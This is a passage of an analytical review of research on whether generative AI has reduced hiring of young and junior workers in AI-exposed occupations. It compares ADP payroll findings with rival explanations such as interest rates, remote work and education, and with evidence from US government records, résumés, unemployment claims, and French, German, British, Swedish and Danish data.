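Newer records of Claude use give a similar result for young workers, with a decline of 8.4 points per unit of automating use. An AI explanation predicts this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young people mainly in jobs where people use Claude to replace work.

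But jobs that are easy to hand over to Claude may also be easy to hand over to older software or to contractors abroad. The occupations with the lowest complementary shares have hardly any Claude use, so comparisons by complementary share partly compare use with non-use. The researchers got similar results when they excluded occupations where Claude is rarely used.

They also had a language model rate how much ADP's job titles depend on "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and on "tacit" knowledge, which comes from practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that require a lot of codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that require a lot of tacit knowledge. This would make sense if AI can do what a new graduate has learned but not what an experienced colleague has picked up. However, the result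 for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. By region, the decline was 21% in the West and 7% in the South. These differences offer some further support for a link to AI, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because states that use a lot of AI differ in many other ways, including how many people work remotely.

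### Other explanations compared

The researchers tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in another respect, such as how sensitive their employment is to interest rates. The table shows, in percentage points, how much lower job growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
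|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

A slump in the technology industry explains little of the gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a 2022 change in US tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. But leaving out computer occupations narrows the gap only from 19.3 points to 19.0, and leaving out technology firms narrows it to 16.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five other measures of AI exposure and found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10–13% on each.

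### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this could explain young people's difficulties without AI. In a downturn, firms hire less and fewer people leave their jobs, so there are few openings for people starting a career. Hiring for exposed jobs peaked in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument about timing doesn't depend on their employer.

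Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to interest rates but has low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes the estimate only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall.

Those two nearly identical numbers make the reply look stronger than it is. The sensitivity measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the unusually rapid increases of 2022 affected office jobs. It also doesn't separate young workers from older ones, although Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument is about newcomers.

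A general hiring freeze could also hurt young people more in exposed jobs, because those jobs more often require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both. A general freeze is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation.

Researchers writing in ProMarket used Swedish job adverts to separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. A decline in adverts caused by interest rates should have started then, while one caused by AI should have started only after ChatGPT's release and mainly in exposed occupations. The researchers found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline. Because adverts don't record the age of the person hired, this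 is stronger evidence against a large early effect of AI on hiring in general than against a gap among young workers.

Interest rates are therefore still a plausible cause of the early decline, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute partly to factors other than AI. But interest rates don't explain well why the gap kept growing into 2026.

### Remote work

AI-exposed jobs are largely the ones that went remote during the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on AI exposure and on remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that remote work makes junior staff a worse investment because they are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues. They cite earlier research which found that software engineers who sit near their colleagues get 18% more feedback on their work.

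Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires, mostly reconstructed from résumés, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and exposure to remote work each predicted a falling share of junior recruits when considered alone. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

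The paper illustrates the size of the remote-work effect by comparing financial analysts with carpenters. Relative to hiring for carpentry jobs, about one in every 20 new hires for analyst jobs had shifted from junior to senior workers by 2025.

Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer junior people in 2023–2025 than similar firms that did not. The ADP study has no equivalent test for AI adoption, because ADP removes firms' identities and the researchers can't tell which firms adopted AI.

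When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found that, among jobs that people can't do from home, exposed occupations grew more slowly. They then repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as possible with ADP data and got the opposite result. By 2025, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a 1.5-point fall in the junior share of new hires, even after they allowed for remote work, while the effect of remote work disappeared.

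The 1.5 points measure the change since 2019. In the same analysis, the figures for 2018 and 2022 were each about 0.6 points below the 2019 figure, and generative AI can't explain either difference. Only about 0.9 of the 1.5 points appeared after 2022.

The two teams used different records and different definitions of a junior worker. Lambert and Schindler mainly define juniors by the seniority of their role, whereas the ADP analysis defines them by age. If a firm gives a 24-year-old a more senior title, its count of junior hires falls under the first definition but not the second. When two measures are this closely related, small differences in the data can determine which one appears to explain the result in a statistical model.

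Remote work and AI may both help explain the decline in junior hiring. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. On that account, remote work started the decline and made it easier for AI to continue it. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on jobs, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

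### Education

Controlling for education weakens the result more than anything else the researchers tried. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Among firms with records since 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One possible reason is that the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers found recent graduates less well prepared. AI-exposed occupations have more graduates, so employment among their young workers would then have fallen even without AI, and the smaller figures would be the better estimates.

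But education could also be part of how AI affects jobs. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, controlling for education removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure, and the larger figures, which don't control for it, are better estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the two sets of figures as the ends of a range.

The data cannot settle this because there are too few comparable occupations. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made only a modest difference. This suggests that something has reduced demand for young graduates in general, including those in less exposed jobs. Where at most 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and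 fell in the most exposed ones, a difference that worse university teaching can't easily explain.

With all three controls in the table, the estimated gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That range includes both no gap and the full 18 points.

### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues report in a 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, that conditions in these jobs were worsening before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the paper and also find changes before ChatGPT in their own data. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, because office workers kept their jobs while restaurants and shops closed. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points.

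Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide this fall into two parts. The first 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom, returning exposed jobs roughly to their 2018–2019 relative position by November 2022. The other 17 points have taken them well below it. If the decline were just a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022.

This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but the speed of the decline gives less support to the case that AI caused it. Exposed jobs lost about 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or roughly 0.4 points a month in both periods. These averages may hide changes within each period, but they show no break at ChatGPT's release.

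AI could still have become the cause just as the pandemic effect ended. Or a longer-lasting cause, such as remote work or weaker demand for graduates, may have been present throughout. Erik Brynjolfsson told OPB that AI is "not the whole story", and these earlier trends are one of the best reasons to agree.

### How well ADP's clients represent the country

The American Community Survey (ACS) shows a much smaller gap than the ADP payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 2.2 points less than in the least exposed fifth, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points, far outside that range. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, doesn't help reconcile the two figures.

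The two sources agree closely about the office jobs at the centre of the debate.

| Industries | Gap in ADP, 2022–2024 | Gap in ACS, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 points | −4.9 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
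| Leisure and other services | −8.0 points | −1.5 points |

Professional services, information and finance account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but 22% nationally. This exaggerates the overall gap only slightly, since a rough calculation that gives ADP's industries their national weights reduces it from 13 points to about 11. Most of the gap therefore comes from different trends within the other industries, above all education, health and public administration.

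The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected respondents' weights in the 2024 survey, and it advises against comparing population totals across years. If the researchers count respondents without weighting them, the survey's gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still much smaller than the gap in the ADP data.

Total employment at ADP's fixed set of firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice as fast as national payrolls. The sample excludes new firms, so if they are hiring more young office workers while large, established firms hire fewer, the ADP study would capture only the decline. The researchers say that results are similar when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but new businesses may be less likely to use ADP.

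A Census Bureau study of government records finds a broadly similar pattern by age and industry, so the direction of the ADP result is probably right. The 19% is less certain as a national figure. The evidence of a large gap is much stronger for young people in professional services, information and finance, where two very different sources give similar results.

### The effect on total employment

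Even if the 19% shortfall held nationwide, it would be hard to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and 57% of young workers in the study were in the two most exposed groups. Exposed young workers were therefore about 4.2% of all workers. Their employment is 21 points lower, relative to its 2022 level, than it would have been if it had kept pace:

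0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009

Total employment would be 0.9% lower, a reduction of about 1.4 million jobs out of roughly 160 million. That is a lot of young people, but it averages around 33,000 jobs a month over 43 months. If the age group's share were as high as 10%, the reduction would be 1.2%. If the gap were 2.2 points, as in the ACS, the reduction would be less than 0.1%, or about 150,000 jobs.

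The net loss of jobs would probably be smaller than 0.9%, because some young people who didn't get AI-exposed jobs found other work. National employment can therefore be stable even if young accountants and programmers face a serious problem.

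## Entry-level hiring in government records, résumés and European data

The 19% shortfall comes from data on the clients of a single payroll company. If employers are offering young people fewer AI-exposed jobs, the decline should also appear in other sources. Economists have looked for it in US government wage records, household surveys, online résumés and unemployment claims, and in data from several European countries.

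### American employers' wage records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) to study workers aged 22 to 24. Because these records don't include occupations, Tucker ranked each industry in each state by its exposure to AI.

Employment of these young workers fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed ones. The shortfall in the ADP payroll data was 15% at about the same date, in mid-2025. In both datasets, most of the decline came from reduced hiring.

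The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms had fewer young workers. If a group of firms employs 1,000 young people and hires 100 a quarter, its hiring rate is 10%. If employment later falls to 880 and the firms hire 88 a quarter, the rate is 10% again, although they are hiring 12% fewer people.

A 12% drop across whole industries is surprisingly large if AI is the only cause. Even in the most exposed industries, some young people do work that AI hardly affects. If 60% of the young workers in these industries had exposed jobs and nothing changed for the rest, employment in the exposed jobs would have to fall by 20% to produce a 12% drop overall. Either young people in those jobs have done even worse than the ADP data suggest, or something else is reducing young people's employment throughout these industries. Tucker's data don't include occupations, so we can't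 use them to tell which explanation is right.

Some of Tucker's other results support AI as an explanation. When ChatGPT was released, firms suddenly became less likely to replace young workers who left, compared with older workers in the same industries. The link between AI exposure and lower youth employment also appears in most sectors, not only in technology. But some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker mentions remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. Interest rate shocks may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points, though they don't explain why hiring fell so quickly.

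### Programmers and new job starts

The Current Population Survey (CPS) records occupations but includes too few young programmers to track separately, so Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve Board economists, studied programmers of all ages in *AI and Coder Employment*. They defined "coders" as people in the ten or so occupations where programming matters most, which together account for 3.7% of US employment.

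Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by only about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown could come from trouble in the technology industry, which would affect receptionists there as well as programmers. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders:

Expected coder growth = sum over industries of (share of coders working in the industry × the industry's employment growth)

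If half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 4% and half in one that grows by 2%, coder employment would be expected to grow by 3%. If it grows by only 1%, the 2-point shortfall is specific to coders. In the actual data, coders were already falling behind their industries by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT, and afterwards they fell behind by a further 3.2 points a year.

Over three years, this amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many would-be coders presumably found other work and AI may have created demand elsewhere. Coder employment was still growing, so programmers as a whole were not in the turmoil that *AI 2027* describes for junior software engineers in late 2026.

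The slowdown was almost as large in industries with few coders, which is evidence against the 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development being the main cause. Jobs with little exposure to AI showed no similar slowdown in most of the tests. However, roughly half of the estimates lost statistical significance when the researchers changed the definition of a coder to make the group about a quarter larger or smaller.

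In a March 2026 paper, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used the same survey to study young people directly. Their new exposure measure counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Uses that automate a task get full weight, and uses that complement the worker get half. By this measure, AI covers 75% of a computer programmer's tasks. It covers 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs overall, although it could in theory speed up 94% of them. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage.

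The survey interviews the same people in consecutive months, so Massenkoff and McCrory could count how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job. Their monthly rate of starting jobs in the most exposed quarter of occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. Starts in jobs with no exposure held steady at about 2% a month, and workers over 25 showed no similar decline. The 14% drop is only just statistically significant, and survey respondents often misreport job changes. Hiring for exposed jobs was also unusually strong in early 2022, which makes the later drop look larger.

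Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations did not rise. This is consistent with the hiring result, because the survey records no previous occupation for people seeking a first job. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed paper, attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, and less to layoffs or unemployed people's difficulty in finding jobs.

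The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI exposure does not appear to be behind the weak job market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and is still lower than in 2017. If AI were pushing many graduates out of office work and into café jobs, this share should have risen more. But the share covers only graduates who have jobs, so it misses those who are still looking or have gone back to university.

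### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

None of these studies identifies which employers use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to identify them from LinkedIn résumés and job adverts. The May 2026 version covers about 281,000 US firms and 161 million jobs held since 2015. They searched 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the ones seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted any firm with at least one such advert by March 2025 as an adopter.

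Junior employment at the 10,433 adopters followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell, and after six quarters was down about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Among juniors at adopting firms, jobs in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to jobs in the least exposed ones. The decline in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring, and junior staff became less likely to leave.

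This result seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helps inexperienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how both findings can be true. Suppose a firm has ten junior analysts, five who collect data and five who write reports. AI takes over the data collection and makes the writing 25% faster, so the firm needs only four analysts to produce the same number of reports. It would need more than four if AI let juniors take over some of their seniors' work, or if cheaper reports attracted more clients.

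The adverts offer some support for this explanation. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' adverts for junior jobs, relative to other firms' adverts, but not in their adverts for senior jobs. The researchers found little sign that juniors were taking over senior work. The difference for junior jobs is only marginally significant and comes from a sample of 1,000 firms.

### The problem with comparing adopters

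Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do were already different from those that don't, so a difference in hiring between the two groups may not be an effect of AI. Comparing these groups may still seem better than comparing occupations, because it measures what employers do rather than what AI could do.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
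| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |
| Firms with headquarters in California | 20% | 14% |

A shock to large Californian technology firms would therefore look like an effect of AI adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger reduced this problem by comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm and allowing for trends in each industry. They also found no evidence that junior employment at adopting firms responds unusually strongly to interest rates. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because many adopters are probably the sort of firms that embraced it, and Lambert and Schindler found that firms advertising remote jobs later hired relatively fewer juniors.

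Growing firms may also be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide job losses. Banque de France (2026) analysed a survey of euro-area firms and found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected faster employment growth. AI may be helping them expand, or firms that were already expanding may have had more money to spend on it.

Even if firms adopted AI at random, comparing adopters with non-adopters could give the wrong answer for the economy as a whole, because work moves between firms. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 juniors and only one adopts AI.

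| What happens | Adopter's juniors | Rival's juniors | Apparent effect of AI | Actual change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter cuts 20 jobs and the rival hires all 20 people | 80 | 120 | −33% | 0 |
| The adopter takes clients from the rival, which cuts 20 jobs | 100 | 80 | +25% | −20 |

Comparing occupations avoids some of this, since no individual firm decides which jobs AI is good at. But exposed occupations also differ from others in education, remote work and much else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider comparisons of adopters promising, though they warn that firms may change their hiring before they adopt AI and that researchers measure adoption poorly.

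Poor measurement of AI adoption is a serious problem in the résumé study, because only 3.7% of its firms count as adopters. A law firm whose staff all use ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it has never advertised for an AI specialist. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, and they are likely to become more common because ordinary use is now widespread. In early 2026, two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees reported using generative AI, according to Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France.

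### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims can show whether firms are dismissing people as well as hiring fewer. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches claimants' previous occupations to AI exposure scores. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in this share and no statewide surge in claims through May 2026. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows no dramatic change since then. Claims from exposed occupations fell by 1.3% in October, to about 49,800 on a three-month average.

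Some groups did worse. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than 50% and also stayed high. The 2023 peak coincided with the tech layoffs that followed the pandemic hiring boom, so it is poor evidence of an AI effect. The high level in 2026 is harder to attribute to those layoffs, but the claims data don't show why people lost their jobs.

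Hyman and colleagues checked whether unemployment claims would reveal AI layoffs by examining six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and roughly 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The data can therefore reveal large AI layoffs, provided these employers were telling the truth about the reason.

Unemployment claims are almost useless for measuring a decline in entry-level hiring. Californians need enough previous earnings to qualify for benefits, so graduates who haven't been hired usually can't claim. The researchers found no disproportionate rise in claims from young people in exposed occupations, which they say is unsurprising because young workers are less likely to claim.

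### France, Germany, Britain and Sweden

French data show a similar decline in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are also ending. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. The fall in permanent hires may be partly because employers are offering young people temporary contracts instead.

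The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) introduced an early indicator for Germany. It shows employment of people starting their careers falling in occupations exposed to AI, while overall employment remains stable. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, sees "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI". Germany's economy has barely grown since 2022, which would normally discourage firms from hiring beginners, so this indicator alone is weak evidence about AI.

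Hosseini and Lichtinger note that Bouke Klein Teeselink's research links AI to declines in junior employment in Britain. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain. Britain is a less independent test than France or Germany because it resembles the United States in several ways, including how much office staff work from home.

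In Sweden, Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) compared workers within the same employers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. Employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. The Swedish job adverts in ProMarket could not show this age gap, which is much smaller than the one in the ADP data.

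The 2022 US tax change can't explain why French firms hire fewer beginners. Higher interest rates are harder to rule out, because the European Central Bank began raising rates in July 2022, four months after the Federal Reserve and four months before ChatGPT appeared. But it cut them from 4% to 2% between June 2024 and June 2025. If high rates were the main cause, young people's prospects in jobs exposed to AI should have begun to improve in the euro area. The German indicator still showed a decline in 2026, though a weak economy could have delayed a recovery.

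Dismissing a permanent employee in France is difficult and expensive, so an employer who is unsure how many junior staff it will need in three years has a strong reason not to hire. This applies whether the uncertainty comes from AI or a trade war. American firms can dismiss people much more easily, but they too have mainly cut hiring, so employment protection can't be the only reason firms adjust this way. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* argues that AI's effects probably became visible earlier in the United States because it has a flexible labour market and early adopters. A smaller decline in Europe would therefore not show that AI has no effect there.

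Differences in remote work could provide a better test. French employees work from home less than British and American ones, so if remote work were the main cause, the decline should be smaller in France. Existing studies can't show whether it is, because they cover different ages, contracts and types of employment.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Employers have cut hiring of young or junior people in work exposed to AI, while total employment has held up. This is the most consistent finding, and it appears in payroll records, government records, résumés and French contracts. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found that AI-related changes came mainly through hiring rather than the displacement of existing workers.

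The studies are not fully independent, because several use Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Crane and Soto compared those scores with Anthropic's usage data and found that only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth on one measure were also in the most exposed fifth on the other. Both measures put nearly all coders in the most exposed fifth, so the evidence about programmers depends least on the choice of measure.

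The studies disagree most about when the decline began.

| Study | Group | Estimated decline | When the gap appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | Ages 22–24 in the most exposed industries | 12% in ten quarters | At ChatGPT's release, with some earlier shifts |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff at adopting firms | About 9% in six quarters | Early 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Ages 22–25 starting exposed jobs | 14% fewer starts | 2024 |
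| Crane and Soto | Coders of all ages | About 3 points off annual growth | Mostly from mid-2024 |

It is difficult to explain an immediate fall in junior employment by AI doing junior workers' tasks. In the résumé data, about 30 firms a month posted their first advert for an AI specialist before 2023, so only around 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had advertised by the time junior employment at the group began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls did start rising in late 2022. If their explanation is right, the early decline reflects managers' expectations of AI, and hiring could recover if those expectations were too optimistic.

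The researchers also measured junior employment from the date of each firm's first advert. They found no significant difference from other firms in the two years before it, and a decline of about 8% two years after it. This is evidence that adoption itself reduced junior employment, but it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the main result, because the average gap had already reached 9% by mid-2024, when roughly a third of the adopters had not yet posted their first advert.

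A start in 2024 would make more sense if employers were responding to tools that had proved useful. However, Crane and Soto's formal test for changes in trend found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They suspect that the test did not separate the end of the pandemic from a later AI effect, which is plausible because the survey is so noisy.

Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that adverts for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell more than adverts for senior ones. They date the start of this gap even earlier, to 2021–2022, and found no abrupt change when ChatGPT was released. Differences in remote work explained the part of the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT. This agrees with Lambert and Schindler but contradicts the ADP analysis, in which the gap mostly remains after accounting for remote work.

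The data sets also conflict about how widespread the decline is. Tucker finds it in most sectors, but the American Community Survey shows the opposite pattern in education, health and public administration. This may be partly because Tucker ranks industries by exposure, while the survey comparison ranks occupations. A hospital's young billing clerks count as highly exposed in the survey comparison, but in Tucker's data they belong to the same industry as its nurses.

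## Surveys and registers of employment as a whole

Several widely quoted studies cover whole workforces instead of young recruits and find little disruption. They use American household surveys, Danish government records, polls of executives and one company's records of what its clients spend on AI. How much they count against the fast-takeoff view, or against the evidence on entry-level hiring, depends on how small an effect each could have detected.

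### What a finding of no effect can mean

A null result is an estimate that economists can't statistically distinguish from zero. It may only mean that the test was weak, though people often take it as proof that nothing happened.

Suppose two studies both estimate that AI changed employment in an occupation by 0%. The first has a 95% confidence interval from −1% to +1%, which rules out a large effect but allows for a loss of half a percent. The second has too little data for a precise estimate, and its interval runs from −15% to +15%. If one job in eight had disappeared, the second study would more likely than not have missed it.

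No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every confidence interval has some width. A null result can at most support the claim that any effect is below a certain size, and only for the outcome the researchers measured. A precise null result for average pay, for instance, is not evidence about hiring.

### The mix of occupations

The best-known American tracker comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, working with a researcher at the Brookings Institution. It tests whether the kinds of jobs people do are changing unusually fast. As the blogger Friedman describes, the team built an occupational dissimilarity index from the Current Population Survey (CPS). The standard formula for such an index is

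D = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of workers now − share of workers at the start|

Take an economy with only three occupations.

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Builders | 20% | 21% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 8 percentage points, and half of that is 4, so 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the total because each person who moves counts twice, once in the occupation they left and once in the one they joined.

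Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compares how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how it changed in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. It reports that the mix has changed only marginally faster this time, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

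Later updates have not changed this conclusion. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted a Yale report as finding a labour market that "largely reflects stability". EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

The researchers say that their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would clearly detect a house burning down. The shortfall among young workers in the ADP payroll data is small enough to miss. If it held nationwide, it would amount to about 0.9% of all jobs, and even if everyone affected had moved to a less exposed occupation, the index would have risen by no more than 0.9 points. In *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by late 2027. If that meant 5 million Americans changing occupation,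 the index would rise by about 3 points, which would be much easier to detect.

Some kinds of disruption would not affect the index. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero. It would also stay at zero if accounting firms hired 45-year-olds instead of 23-year-olds. Sampling errors, however, tend to push the index up because the formula ignores whether a change is positive or negative. Fewer households answer the CPS than in the 1990s, so noise may explain part of the slightly faster recent change.

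The researchers say in the Brookings article that this record resembles *AI as Normal Technology* more than *AI 2027*. But *AI 2027* also describes little disruption outside the AI industry before 2027, and its authors have since moved their dates later. A stable mix of occupations through October 2026 is therefore roughly what both sets of authors expected. It is stronger evidence against scenarios such as Citrini's, in which a wave of white-collar layoffs begins in early 2026.

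### Danish workers and their employers

The most detailed null result comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) invited 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. They received about 25,000 complete responses each time, and the second round covered 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to its registers of everyone's monthly earnings and hours through December 2024. The researchers therefore knew both who used AI and what happened to their pay, which the ADP study could not observe.

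Among workers whose employers encouraged it, AI users earned about 9% more than comparable people who neither used AI nor had such encouragement. To find out whether AI was the reason, Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time:

Effect of AI = change in users' earnings − change in non-users' earnings

Suppose users earned 109 when non-users earned 100, and both groups then got a 6% raise. Users still earn 9% more, but the estimated effect is zero because the gap was just as large before. This is essentially what happened in Denmark, where the whole difference predated ChatGPT.

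In the March 2026 revision of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, the estimates for earnings and hours all centre on zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots every day or said that they saved more than an hour a day. The original 2025 version reached the same conclusion about earnings and hours, but ruled out average effects larger than 1%, as FlowingData (2025) reports.

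A 2% limit rules out large changes in pay, but smaller gains could still be useful. American users told Bick and colleagues that AI saved them 5.4% of their working time. If their pay rose by a third of that, the increase would be 1.8%, which the Danish study could not distinguish from zero. The confidence intervals are wider for single occupations, so the null results for journalists or accountants alone are weaker evidence.

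The method can detect some effects, since it found one on job changes. By December 2024, AI users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means more of them had recently switched. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them enter better-paid work, or people new to a job may find chatbots more useful.

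Humlum and Vestergaard also compared employers. About 43% of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots, and total hours at these workplaces did not change differently from hours elsewhere, with effects above 2% ruled out. Early-career employment had declined in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing, but not especially at the workplaces that encouraged AI. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs. If every such workplace had experienced a fall of that size, the share across all workplaces would have fallen by

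0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The share actually fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, so adoption can explain at most about a quarter of the fall in this comparison. This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which firms that adopt AI stop hiring beginners while other firms hire as before.

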